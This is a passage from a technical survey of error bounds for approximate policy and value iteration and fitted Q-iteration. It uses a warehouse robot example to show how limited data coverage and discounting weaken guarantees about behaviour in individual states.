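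Policy iteration can also converge to a poor policy. If the rewards along the left path come in a different order, so that D is worth −1 while B is still worth 0, left looks better under both evaluations. Policy iteration then settles on left from any start, even though right earns 2 more. The error on the visited states is again zero, but C is estimated at −1 and is actually worth 2, so ε is at least 3. The classical theorem still holds, but it needs a bound on the error in all states, and the algorithm controls the error only in the states the current policy visits. Young and Sutton show that value iteration with the same weighting has the same problem.

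*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that there may be no way to check how good the policies in a cycle are. The parameters can converge while the policy keeps switching, when they settle on the boundary between two regions. According to the survey, policy iteration converges to one policy under special conditions, which arise when it evaluates policies by grouping states. Young and Sutton's function class also groups states, but the weight of each state in the fit changes with the policy. They suggest that keeping the weights fixed during training might help, but would tie the result to whichever policy supplied the data.

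Oscillation probably doesn't explain all the instability of deep networks, whose greedy actions change frequently during training, a phenomenon called *policy churn*. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) argues that the networks in its experiments could represent any value function reasonably well, and that greedy actions changed more often in wider or deeper networks. If a restricted function class were the cause, they should have changed less often in larger networks.

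When policy iteration settles on one policy, the guarantee improves by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The third part in step 3 of the proof disappears because π_{k+1} and π_k are the same, and the inequality becomes L ≤ γL + 2γε. The loss is then at most 2γε/(1 − γ), or 198ε at γ = 0.99. For value iteration, the values must converge as well as the policy. The error in each round then approaches the Bellman residual of the final function, and the direct residual bound gives the same 198ε.

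Guestrin and colleagues could use the better bound in practice. In one of their test problems, the administrator of a computer network can reboot one machine per step. A network of m machines has 2ᵐ states, but the value function is a sum of terms that each depend on a few machines. This structure lets a linear program minimize the largest residual without listing the states. Policy iteration converged in all their experiments, some with more than 10⁴⁰ states, so they could bound the final policy's loss using a residual they had measured.

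### Cycling through recent policies

In the chain example, each round's policy makes a mistake in only one state, but the loss is large because it repeats that mistake at every step. The next round's policy acts correctly in that state and makes its mistake one state further up. Scherrer and Lesner use this pattern to improve the guarantee. Their method cycles through the last m policies instead of following the last one, π_k, forever. It takes the first action from π_k, the second from π_{k−1}, and so on, and returns to π_k after m actions. In the chain, a decision-maker in the bad state incurs the penalty once and then leaves that state, so even with m = 2 the loss is at most 198ε instead of 19,800ε.

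The general argument rests on what the values of value iteration represent. Up to errors, V_k is the return from acting once with π_k, once with π_{k−1}, and so on, which can differ greatly from the return of following π_k forever. Let L be the largest loss of the cycling policy after many rounds. V_{k−1} is within ε/(1 − γ) of V*, so TV_{k−1} is within γε/(1 − γ) of V*. TV_{k−1} also differs from the value of the cycling policy by at most

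ε(γ + γ² + … + γ^(m−1)) + γᵐ(ε/(1 − γ) + L)

The sum covers the errors of the last m − 1 rounds, and the final term covers everything after one full cycle. Together, the two distances give L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ) + γᵐL, and so

L ≤ 2γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ))

This is the classical bound times (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵐ).

| Policies in the cycle, m | Bound at γ = 0.99 | ε at which the bound equals the largest return of 100 |
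|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,800ε | 0.005 |
| 2 | 9,950ε | 0.010 |
| 10 | 2,071ε | 0.048 |
| 100 | 312ε | 0.32 |
| All, after many rounds | 198ε | 0.51 |

Cycling through m = 1/(1 − γ) policies, which is 100 here, gives most of the gain. For a method like DQN, this would mean storing 100 copies of the network and counting steps, since the action in a given state would depend on the count. Cycling is unnecessary with an exact solution, because some policy that ignores the time is always optimal. But with approximate values, the best available guarantee is much better for a cycling policy than for a fixed one.

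Value iteration changes only in which policy it returns. Policy iteration has to evaluate the cycling policy in each round instead of the latest greedy one. If the cycle contains all policies so far, the bound includes an extra term of 2(k − 1)γᵏ times the largest return. At γ = 0.99, this term takes more than 1,200 rounds to fall below 1. This version also doesn't guarantee that the policy improves in each round, even when evaluation is exact. A cycle of fixed length m avoids the extra term. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) extends the method to algorithms between value iteration and policy iteration, and constructs a deterministic problem that shows the guarantee is tight.

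### Other ways to update a policy

Conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, prevents oscillation by changing the policy only slightly in each round. It computes a greedy policy π′ and then switches to the mixture (1 − α)π_k + απ′, which follows π′ with a small probability α. Before each update, it estimates the average one-step gain from following π′ in the states that π_k visits. It sets α in proportion to this gain and stops when the gain is too small. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* proves that the average value over a chosen starting distribution rises in every round until the algorithm stops. The value of an individual state can still fall.

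Policy search by dynamic programming, which Drew Bagnell and colleagues proposed in 2003 for problems with a fixed number of steps, builds a plan backwards from the last step. Each round adds a policy for one earlier step and leaves the later ones unchanged. If L is the largest loss of the current plan and the new policy falls short of the best one-step choice by at most κ, the loss of the extended plan is at most γL + κ. Over many rounds, this bound approaches κ/(1 − γ). It has a single factor of 1/(1 − γ) because each policy in the plan is used for only one step.

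*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares these algorithms with ordinary and cycling policy iteration. Its errors are averages of the greedy shortfall κ, so the bounds also contain coefficients for how well the data cover the relevant states. The table omits those coefficients and other constants. A value error of ε causes a shortfall of at most 2γε, which connects these bounds to the earlier ones.

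| Scheme | Bound on the loss | At γ = 0.99 | Order of the number of rounds | Policies in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | κ/(1 − γ)² | 10,000κ | log(1/κ)/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| Cycling policy iteration | κ/((1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)) | 158κ for m = 100 | log(1/κ)/(1 − γ) | m |
| Policy search by dynamic programming | κ/(1 − γ) | 100κ | log(1/κ)/(1 − γ) | one per round |
| Conservative policy iteration | κ/(1 − γ)² | 10,000κ | 1/κ² | one per round |

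With γ = 0.99, returns of at most 100 and κ = 0.001, the formulas in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* give about 1,150 rounds for ordinary policy iteration and up to 700 billion for conservative policy iteration. In practice, people use a fixed α such as 0.1, which works well, but the guarantee of steady improvement covers only much smaller steps. Under uniform error, conservative policy iteration has no better constant in its bound, despite needing more rounds. Its advantage is the coverage coefficient, which depends only on the states that an optimal policy visits.

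λ-policy iteration, which Bertsekas and Sergey Ioffe introduced in 1996, varies how thoroughly each round evaluates the new policy. Value iteration applies T_π once after each greedy step, and policy iteration in effect applies it infinitely often. λ-policy iteration takes a weighted average over all numbers of applications, with weights that shrink by a factor λ each time, so λ = 0 is value iteration and λ = 1 is policy iteration. Scherrer (2007), in *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration*, proves that the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² holds for every λ. The usual contraction proof fails for any λ above 0, because two almost equal value functions can have different greedy policies, and the update can then move them far apart.

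If the policy settles while the values may still be changing, the guarantee depends on λ through the factor 2γ(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this factor falls from 19,800 at λ = 0 to about 10,000 at λ = 0.5, 2,158 at λ = 0.9 and 198 at λ = 1. A larger λ means more thorough evaluation, which takes more computation per round but gives a better bound if the policy settles.

### Average reward without discounting

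For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a computer network, the natural objective is often the undiscounted average reward per step, J. For any fixed policy, J is the limit of (1 − γ)V^π(s) as γ approaches 1. Multiplying the classical bound by 1 − γ gives 2γε/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the discounted theorem gives no guarantee about J, however small ε is.

Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023), in *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proved the first finite bounds for approximate policy iteration in this setting. They assume that under every policy, each state can be reached from every other. Each state then has a positive long-run share of the time under every policy. Let p be the smallest such share over all states and policies. In each round, a measure of the distance from the best average reward J* shrinks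 by a factor of 1 − p, and the new errors add at most κ + 2ε. Here ε is the error in the relative values, which compare each state with a reference state. Summing over the rounds gives, in the long run,

J* − J ≤ ((1 + p)κ + 2ε)/p

The factor 1/p therefore replaces 1/(1 − γ), and the bound goes to zero as the errors do. But p can be extremely small. The shares of all states add up to 1, so with 1,000 states p is at most 0.001, and the bound is at least 2,000ε even with an exact greedy step. One rarely visited state is enough to make the guarantee useless for the whole problem. If some policy spends only one step in 100,000 at the edge of the loading dock, the bound is at least 200,000ε, and the starting error takes about 69,000 rounds to halve.

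Murthy and colleagues point out that approximate policy iteration usually performs much better than the classical bound suggests. They also compare their result with two analyses of Politex, an algorithm whose policy changes slowly from round to round. Those analyses use this slow change to avoid p, and their constants depend instead on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. But they rely on a method of estimating values that is often too demanding in practice.

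If some policies never reach certain states, Murthy and colleagues make every policy act at random with a small probability, which lowers the average reward only slightly in most problems. But p can then be tiny. If a policy can reach a state only through ten random actions in a row, each with probability 0.01, it gets there about once in 10²⁰ steps. Random actions also don't help when no action leads back to a state. If a robot can't climb back after falling off the dock, the assumption fails under every policy, so the bound doesn't apply to problems with irreversible accidents.

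## Bounds that use average error and depend on data coverage

Most of the bounds so far depend on the largest error over all states, but regression controls only the average error over the distribution ν that generated the data. In the 2000s, Rémi Munos, Csaba Szepesvári and others therefore restated the bounds in terms of average error. Their versions contain an extra factor, the concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often relevant policies visit some states than those states appear in the training data.

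### What regression controls

Least squares weights each state by its share of the data. For the warehouse robot, the edge of the loading dock has a share of 1/100,000, so a sample of 10,000 transitions has about a 90% chance of including none from the edge. If so, the fitted value there depends entirely on how the function class extrapolates from other states.

Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gives an example in which the fit itself depends on the error measure. The states form a chain, with a reward of 1 per step in the two end states and 0 elsewhere. The end states are absorbing. In between, the decision-maker moves left or right, and each move fails with probability 0.1. The function class contains only straight lines. Starting from zero, one exact Bellman step gives 1 at both ends and 0 everywhere else. With 1,000 states, the best fits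 are:

| What the regression minimises | Best fit | Error by that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.5 in every state | 0.5 |
| Root mean square error | 0.002 in every state | 0.045 |
| Mean absolute error | 0 in every state | 0.002 |

The lower two fits have almost no error under their own measures, yet they miss both rewards. Later rounds also produce constant functions, so the two actions always tie and every policy is greedy.

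### From the largest error to the average

For N equally weighted states, the largest error is at most N times the mean absolute error. Substituting this into the classical bound introduces a factor of N, which makes the bound useless in a large state space. Munos instead bounds the loss state by state. Suppose value iteration makes an error e_k in round k, so that V_{k+1} = TV_k + e_k, and let π_n be the greedy policy for V_n. P_π f denotes the average of a function f over the next state under policy π.

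1. T takes the best action, which looks at least as good as the optimal policy's action, so V* − V_{k+1} ≤ γP_{π*}(V* − V_k) + |e_k|. The greedy policy π_k gives a limit from the other side: V* − V_{k+1} ≥ γP_{π_k}(V* − V_k) − |e_k|.
2. Repeating these inequalities over all rounds bounds the error of V_n in a state s. Each past error |e_k| enters with a factor γ^(n−k−1), averaged over the states that the policies reach n − k − 1 steps after s.
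3. Acting greedily on V_n adds up the value errors along the path of π_n.
4. Apart from a term for the starting error, the loss in s is therefore at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times a weighted average of |e_k(y)| over rounds k and states y. The weight of y depends on how likely certain sequences of policies are to reach it from s.

Replacing every |e_k(y)| with the largest error gives back the classical bound. Munos instead averages over starting states from μ and compares the states that the policies reach with the states in the data. The comparison uses the ratio

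c(m) = max over π₁, …, π_m and y of Pr(s_m = y | s₀ ∼ μ, π₁, …, π_m) / ν(y)

If policies reach y after m steps with probability at most c(m)ν(y), the average of |e_k| over the states they reach is at most c(m) times its average over the data. The concentrability coefficient combines these ratios:

C = (1 − γ)² Σ mγ^(m−1) c(m), summed over m ≥ 1

The weights add up to 1, so C is itself an average of the ratios c(m). If every round has a weighted error ‖e_k‖p,ν of at most ε, the loss after many rounds satisfies

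‖V* − V^π‖p,μ ≤ 2γ C^(1/p) ε/(1 − γ)²

For p = 1, the left side is the return gap Δ. For p = 2, it is the root mean square loss, which is at least as large as Δ, so the bound also holds for Δ.

*Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2008) proves a bound of the same form for policy iteration, with Bellman residuals as the errors.

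### How large the coefficient can be

The maximum in c(m) includes bad policies as well as good ones, because nobody knows in advance which policies training will produce. If any sequence of policies can reach a state y with ν(y) = 0, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Even when the data cover every state, the coefficient varies greatly, as the table shows for 1,000 states with uniform starting and data distributions. The last column gives the largest one-step ratio, C_ν = max P(y|s,a)/ν(y), which appears in a stronger theorem below.

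| Problem | C | C_ν |
|---|---|---|
| Every action leads to a uniformly random state | 1 | 1 |
| Each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chain with rewards at both ends, γ = 0.9 | at most 18 | 1,000 |
| The same chain, γ = 0.99 | at most 180 | 1,000 |
| Some policy leads from every state straight to state 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the chain, probability accumulates at state 1 under a policy that always goes left. After m steps, the probability of being in that state is at most 1 + 0.9m times its share of the data, whatever the chain's length. With γ = 0.9 and a mean absolute error of 0.002, the bound on Δ is 180 × 18.1 × 0.002, or about 6.5. The classical bound, even with the smallest achievable maximum error of 0.5, is 90, which exceeds the maximum of 10 that any policy can earn. On a chain of a million states, the average-error bound falls to about 0.007,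 while the classical bound remains at 90.

The warehouse robot is a harder case. Suppose some policy can move the robot from the start to the edge of the dock in one step and keep it there. Every c(m) is then 1/0.00001, so C = 100,000. Suppose also that the regression errors in each round equal those in the table of the robot's value errors, and that the dock always has its barrier.

| p | Weighted error ε | C^(1/p) | Product |
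|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0117 | 100,000 | 1,170 |
| 2 | 0.253 | 316 | 80 |
| 10 | 25.3 | 3.16 | 80 |

A larger p reduces the coefficient's effect but raises the measured error. The product can't fall below 80, because a policy that stays at the edge encounters an error of 80 at every step. The bound multiplies this product by 2γ/(1 − γ)². If a policy can reach the dock while the barrier is missing, C is infinite for every p, since the data contain no such state.

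### Squared ratios and fading errors

Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, refine these bounds in two ways. They replace the largest density ratio with an average, and they give later rounds more weight than earlier ones. After K rounds with errors e₀, …, e_{K−1}, their bound on the mean loss is

2γ/(1 − γ)² × [√(C_r Σ α_k^(2r) ‖e_k‖²2,ν) + a term that shrinks as γᴷ]

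with α_k = (1 − γ)γ^(K−k−1)/(1 − γ^(K+1)). The bound holds for any r between 0 and 1, which moves the weights α_k between the errors and the coefficient C_r, so one can choose the r that gives the smallest bound. It applies to both value iteration and policy iteration, each with its own C_r. For policy iteration, the coefficient involves the optimal policy and at most two others at a time, while c(m) allows a different policy at every step.

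The weights α_k shrink exponentially towards the start of training. At γ = 0.99, an error made 229 rounds before the end has a tenth of the weight of one made in the last round. Farahmand and colleagues conclude that it is better to devote more data and computing time to the later rounds. They tested this on a chain of 100 states with two actions, using a table of values and drawing fresh samples every 20 rounds. They compared drawing the same number of samples each time with drawing more as training went on, keeping the total almost the same. The growing schedule gave clearly lower mean error in Q. They didn't report the return of the resulting policies.

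To build C_r, they replace the largest ratio with the root mean square of the ratio over the data:

(E_{y∼ν} [(probability of reaching y / ν(y))²])^(1/2)

They compare the two measures on a chain of 1,000 states with uniform data and a single policy that drifts towards state 1. Episodes start uniformly in states 400 to 600. At the start, the largest ratio is about 5 and the root mean square ratio is about 2.2. Once nearly all the probability has gathered in state 1, these ratios are about 1,000 and 32. With N states, the two coefficients therefore approach N and √N.

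This comparison overstates the improvement. Farahmand and colleagues say that the factor in the bound falls from order N^(1/2) to N^(1/4). But for root mean square errors, the older bound already takes the square root of the largest ratio, and that square root is also about 32 at the end of the chain. No proof could give a smaller factor there, because an error of 1 in state 1 alone has a root mean square of 0.032 over the data but 1 under a policy that stays in state 1. Their theorem also gives a factor of order N^(1/2) when the loss is a mean and the errors are root mean squares.

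The refinement helps when policies visit a poorly covered state only occasionally. Suppose the robot spends 0.1% of its time at the edge of the dock, which makes up 0.001% of the data, and otherwise visits states in proportion to the data. The largest ratio is 100 and its square root is 10, but the root mean square ratio is only 1.05. The coefficient is nearly 1 because occasional visits to a state with a large error change the average very little. The coefficient is still infinite if a relevant policy can reach a state with no data.

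### Average loss and single states

All these results bound a loss averaged over a distribution that the user chooses. If the user chooses the distribution of starting states, the average is the return gap. Farahmand and colleagues mention the long-run distribution of an optimal policy as another common choice. The chain with rewards at both ends shows that the loss in one state can far exceed the average. Every policy is greedy in this chain, including one that turns back just before either end and so never collects a reward if it starts in an inner state. At γ = 0.9, that policy's average loss over the 1,000 states is about 0.16, well within the bound of 6.5. But in the state next to either end, it loses the full 8.9 that the best policy would earn.

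A guarantee for every state needs better coverage. Munos obtains one by placing all of μ on one state at a time. The loss in every state is then at most 2γC_ν^(1/p)ε/(1 − γ)², with the one-step ratio C_ν in place of C. In the chain, C_ν is 1,000 and the bound is 360, above the largest possible return of 10. C_ν is small only if every transition is noisy enough to spread over many states that the data cover well. If a single action leads with certainty to the edge of the dock, C_ν is at least 100,000. If any action can lead to a state with no data, C_ν is infinite. The same coverage problem arises when the reward function is learned from data.

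### What the function class must contain

The theorems above assume that each round's average error is small. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, work out when regression can achieve this. Even with unlimited data, the error in a round can't be smaller than the distance from TV_k to the nearest function in the class F. They call the largest such distance the inherent Bellman error:

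b = max over f in F of min over f′ in F of ‖f′ − Tf‖p,ν

The error b is zero if applying T to any function in the class gives another function in the class, a property called Bellman completeness. By the theorem, for any chosen ε > 0, with enough samples and rounds, the loss is at most 2γC^(1/p)b/(1 − γ)² + ε with high probability.

A class can contain the correct value function and still have a large inherent Bellman error. In the earlier divergence example, T changes the values θ and 2θ to 2γθ in both states, and the nearest function in the class is a root mean square distance of 0.63γθ away. This distance grows without limit as θ does, so b is infinite. If the class admits only values between 0 and 100, θ is at most 50. With γ = 0.99, the distance is largest at θ = 50, where T gives 99 in both states and the nearest function in the class has values 50 and 100, so b is about 35. A class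 containing only the correct function would have b = 0, so enlarging a class can make the bound worse.

In smooth problems, however, richer classes eventually help. Munos and Szepesvári assume that rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state. TV is then smooth for any bounded V, so classes such as polynomials or wavelets can approximate it more closely as they grow richer. If the class grows at a suitable rate with the amount of data, the loss goes to zero. The argument still requires a finite C.

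### How much data the bounds require

Jamieson (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration*, gives the current textbook form of the guarantee, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a class of |F| functions. The coefficient C is now the largest ratio between any policy's occupancy and the data distribution, over states and actions together. After K rounds on n independent transitions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

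Δ ≤ 2√C/(1 − γ)² × [√(20 ln(2|F|²K/δ)/n)/(1 − γ) + √3 b] + 2γᴷ/(1 − γ)²

Here b is a root mean square distance. The term with n comes from limited data, the term with b from the function class, and the last term from stopping after K rounds. Only the term with b remains when n and K go to infinity.

With γ = 0.99, a largest return of 100, a million functions, δ = 0.01 and good coverage (C = 10), keeping each of the three terms below 1 requires about 990 rounds, an inherent Bellman error of at most 0.000009, and about 3 × 10¹⁶ transitions. The number of transitions is proportional to C, so at C = 100,000 it is ten thousand times larger. No practical dataset is close to this large. Munos and Szepesvári note that practitioners often find fitted value iteration well behaved, so the formula is more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for predicting its size.

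The guarantee also depends on how the data were collected. Munos and Szepesvári use a simulator that can draw next states from any state and action. They find that reusing one set of samples in every round does no serious harm and can require fewer samples than drawing fresh ones when γ is close to 1. Antos and colleagues have only a single recorded trajectory. They assume that distant parts of it are nearly independent and that the policy that produced it takes every action in every state with at least some minimum probability. Apart from logarithmic factors, their sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Halving the error in Jamieson's formula for independent transitions takes four times as much.

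A single trajectory also makes it hard to minimise the Bellman residual directly, because of the noise term that DQN's frozen copy holds constant. Suppose an action has no reward and leads with equal probability to states valued at 0 and 2. At γ = 0.9, the targets are 0 and 1.8, so the correct value, 0.9, has zero residual. But its squared distance from either target is 0.81, which is the variance of the targets. Minimising a squared error that includes this variance favours functions that are too flat. Antos and colleagues fit another function to the same targets and subtract its squared error, so that the variance cancels.

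### Why coverage and a correct value function are not enough

The bound includes the term with b because the proof requires more of the class than containing Q*. Jamieson explains that each round's target is Tf, where f is the function the previous round produced, so the class must approximate Tf for every f it contains.

A better algorithm can't remove this difficulty in general. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, cite a 2021 result by Dylan Foster and colleagues that rules out a guarantee with a polynomial number of samples unless the class satisfies Bellman completeness. Good coverage and a class that contains the correct value function are therefore not enough, even together. Lee and Ryu also cite a 2019 paper by Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang as showing that some coverage assumption is necessary. So the terms with C and b reflect real obstacles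 to learning from fixed data, even if their exact form depends on the proof.

Some methods require the data to cover only the states and actions that an optimal policy visits. According to Lee and Ryu, earlier average-reward analyses of this kind make much stronger assumptions about the structure of the problem in exchange for this weaker requirement.

### Recent work on fitted Q-iteration

Lee and Ryu extend fitted Q-iteration to the undiscounted average reward. Murthy and colleagues' bounds for this objective assume that each state can be reached from every other under every policy. Earlier analyses of learning from fixed data with function approximation made similar assumptions or required linear transitions and rewards. Lee and Ryu assume only an optimality equation in which the best average reward is the same from every starting state.

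Without discounting, the values can grow in every round, and ordinary value iteration may never reach a good policy. Their algorithm therefore multiplies each fitted function by k/(k + 2) in round k, which pulls it back towards the starting function of zero. If D is the root mean square distance between that starting function and the solution of the optimality equation, the loss in average reward after K rounds is, in every state, at most

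√C_ν × [8D/(K + 2) + 2Kε/3]

More rounds reduce the effect of the starting function but amplify the regression errors. The best K is about √(12D/ε), which gives a bound of about 4.6√(C_ν Dε). Halving the bound requires reducing the regression error to a quarter of its value, whereas in the discounted setting reducing it to half is enough.

The guarantee still requires full coverage, and an inherent Bellman error above zero adds a term that more data can't remove. The guarantee also excludes many irreversible accidents. If the robot can't climb back after falling off the dock, the best average reward it can achieve is lower after the fall than before, so the assumption about starting states fails.

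Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, relax the coverage requirement on actions for problems in which each action is a whole curve, such as a robot's path or the pattern of intensity in a radiation treatment. Density ratios don't work well for such actions, and a good policy may choose curves unlike any in the data. They instead require that when a fitted Q-function has a small error ε on the recorded actions, its error on the policy's actions is at most a constant times ε^ϑ, for some ϑ between 0 and 1.

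In one example, every action the policy can choose lies at least a fixed distance from all recorded actions, yet the condition holds with ϑ = 8/9. The loss shrinks as n^(−2/9), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 23 times as much data. The recorded actions can still determine the values of others because the Q-functions in the example are linear in the action and the policy's actions are smooth. The theory also assumes that some function of the right form approximates each regression target at all actions, including those absent from the data. A sudden drop in value just outside the recorded actions would violate that assumption.

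Bounds that use average error still require data that covers the states. Lin and colleagues limit both the average error over the states a learned policy visits and how much one transition can amplify an error. Their guarantee applies to the average return from the starting states.

They also trained policies to swing up a pendulum, with a torque that could vary within each decision interval. The learned actions were further from the recorded ones than the recorded policy's own actions were. To see whether this distance mattered, they measured how much the Q-function changed in its last round of training. With a neural network, the mean squared change was about the same at learned and recorded actions. With kernel regression, the ratio between the two rose as the dataset grew, although the distances followed the same pattern. How far an error spreads beyond the data therefore depends on both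 the function class and the data.

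## What a gap in return implies about behaviour in a single state

The bounds for fitted methods mostly limit the return gap Δ, a single number for the whole policy, but someone deciding whether a robot may work near a loading dock needs to know about one action in one state. The performance difference lemma connects the two. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it for any two policies. If one of the policies is optimal, the lemma splits Δ exactly into the losses in return from the other policy's individual actions.

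### The performance difference lemma

Define the forfeit of action a in state s as

g(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

This is the return lost by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for an optimal action and never negative. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this quantity the "value gap". The derivation of the lemma follows a policy π through states s₀, s₁, … with actions a₀, a₁, … and rewards r₀, r₁, ….

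1. V*(s₀) = Σ γᵗ[V*(s_t) − γV*(s_{t+1})], because all later terms cancel in pairs.
2. Subtracting the return gives V*(s₀) − Σ γᵗr_t = Σ γᵗ[V*(s_t) − r_t − γV*(s_{t+1})].
3. For a given state and action, r_t + γV*(s_{t+1}) averages to Q*(s_t,a_t), so each bracket averages to g(s_t,a_t).
4. Averaging over episodes gives Δ = E Σ γᵗg(s_t,a_t) = Σ u(s) Σ π(a|s) g(s,a).

The last expression sums over states and then over actions, and u(s) is again the expected discounted number of visits to s. In the two-state problem that reaches the greedy-policy bound, staying in A loses 1.98 per visit and the policy makes 100 discounted visits to A, so the lemma gives the loss of 198 found earlier. The lemma is an identity, so it holds regardless of training, data coverage or the function class.

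### How often a policy can take a costly action

No forfeit is negative, so the actions that each forfeit at least L contribute at most Δ in total. Their expected discounted number is then at most Δ/L.

With γ = 0.99, a largest return of 100, a gap in return of Δ = 1 and a loss threshold of L = 50, the policy takes 100 actions per episode when an action at step t counts with weight γᵗ. The weighted count of actions that each forfeit at least half of the largest return averages at most Δ/L = 0.02. The chance that an episode contains such an action by step t is therefore at most Δ/(γᵗL).

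| Step t | Weight γᵗ | Limit on the chance of a forfeit of 50 or more by step t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 5.5% |
| 200 | 0.134 | 15% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 41% |
| 390 | 0.0198 | none |
| 500 | 0.0066 | none |

A policy that loses 50 at step 500 of every episode and is otherwise optimal has a return gap of only 0.33. From step 459 on, a policy could lose the full 100 in every episode and still have a gap below 1.

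The limit can't be improved without further assumptions, because a policy can reach it by losing exactly L at the first step in a fraction Δ/L of episodes and acting optimally otherwise.

The lemma limits the average forfeit in a state s to Δ/u(s). Suppose the warehouse robot spends 1/100,000 of its discounted time at the edge of the loading dock, so that u = 0.001 there. With Δ = 1, the limit is 1,000, which is ten times the largest possible return. The lemma rules out a policy that always takes an action forfeiting 80 at the edge only if Δ is below 0.08.

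The limit is more useful when non-optimal actions lose a lot of value in every state. If the action gap is at least 0.5 in every state, a policy with Δ = 1 takes at most 2 non-optimal actions out of 100 discounted ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) proves a related result for learning from fixed data. It assumes a positive action gap and a unique best action in every state, and bounds how often the learned policy disagrees with the optimal one. But the bound counts disagreements only in states that the optimal policy visits, so it doesn't cover states that the learned policy enters by mistake.

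### States the policy never visits

If u(s) = 0, the policy's action in s has no effect on Δ, so even a policy with Δ = 0 can take any action there.

Kakade and Langford point out that this is also a problem for training, because methods that follow the gradient of the return are insensitive to improvements in unlikely states, even though a high return may require good behaviour there. In their two-state example, the policy is initially in the second state 20% of the time. As gradient training improves its behaviour in the first state, that share drops as low as 10⁻⁷. The average reward then stays almost flat for a long time because the policy visits the second state too rarely for training to improve its behaviour there.

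Their remedy is to start episodes from a more even distribution of states. If 1% of the robot's episodes start at the edge of the dock, u is at least 0.01 there, and a gap below 0.8 over the new starting states rules out always losing 80 at the edge. This requires that someone knows about the state in advance and can put the robot in it, probably in a simulator.

Safety measures can also keep a policy out of the states where its behaviour matters. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with a separate recovery policy that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region its designers consider safe. The return during training comes from both policies together, and the main policy's actions outside the region don't affect it. Without the recovery policy, the main policy would lose an amount of return that depends on how often it would leave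 the region, and nobody observes that rate in training. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the difference in return shrinks as the region grows, and they assume that the recovery policy stays active after training. On one of their robots, 8.7% of recoveries still ended in a fall.

### Late states

Singh and Yee warned in 1994 that a policy with a small loss in discounted return may still be far from succeeding at its task. When the only aim is to reach a goal, a low discount factor can make going straight there almost equal in value to never arriving. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the goal is 50 steps away. At γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.005.

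Singh and Yee advise choosing rewards and discount factors so that small numerical errors don't prevent a policy from meeting the important criteria. Raising γ helps only up to a point, because it also loosens the bounds. The bound 2ε/(1 − γ) rules out a policy that never reaches this goal only if the Q error ε is below 0.00026 at γ = 0.9, 0.0030 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00048 at γ = 0.999.

*TAIL-Safe* (2026) replaces the discounted sum with a minimum because one safety violation spoils a whole run. Each state and action gets a safety score, which is negative for a violation, and the Bellman operator takes the minimum of the current score and γ times the next value. Earlier successes therefore can't compensate for a violation. But the discount still shrinks late violations. If γ = 0.99, a score of −1 at step 500 becomes −0.0066 at the start, so an estimation error of 0.01 can hide it.

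### Harms the reward does not price

If an action damages something that the reward function omits, taking it may not reduce the return, so even an exactly optimal policy may take it. Other errors in the reward function can have the same effect.

Some reward functions discourage a harm only while the task can still succeed. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, consider a reward that is positive where a task succeeds and zero elsewhere. While success is possible, failure lowers the expected return because it ends the chance of reward. If the system can still avoid failure but can no longer complete the task, every action has a value of zero, including those that lead to failure. Any positive penalty for failure would give those actions a lower value than the ones that avoid it.

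The value an action forfeits also doesn't depend on how harmful an accident is unless the reward does. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a value of 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise. If no policy can arrive safely from a state, every action there has value 0. A car that can't avoid a collision would therefore forfeit no value by accelerating into it.

### What a bound in every state adds

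Suppose the performance loss of a deterministic policy is at most B in every state. The loss in s equals the forfeit of π(s) plus γ times the expected loss in the next state. Neither term is negative, so the policy never chooses an action that forfeits more than B. This holds even in states it never visits or reaches only late, because the loss in each state is discounted from that state onward. A randomized policy can occasionally take a worse action. With B = 1, for example, it can take an action that forfeits 50 with a probability of up to 2%. Both kinds of policy can still cause harms that the reward doesn't penalize.

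A uniform bound on the error in Q limits the loss from individual actions more tightly than a uniform bound on the policy's loss does. If Q̃ is within ε of Q* everywhere, each greedy action loses at most 2ε, as in the proof of the greedy-policy bound, so the policy must take the best action wherever the action gap exceeds 2ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.25, the uniform loss bound is 50 and allows a single action to lose up to 50, while the direct argument limits that loss to 0.5.

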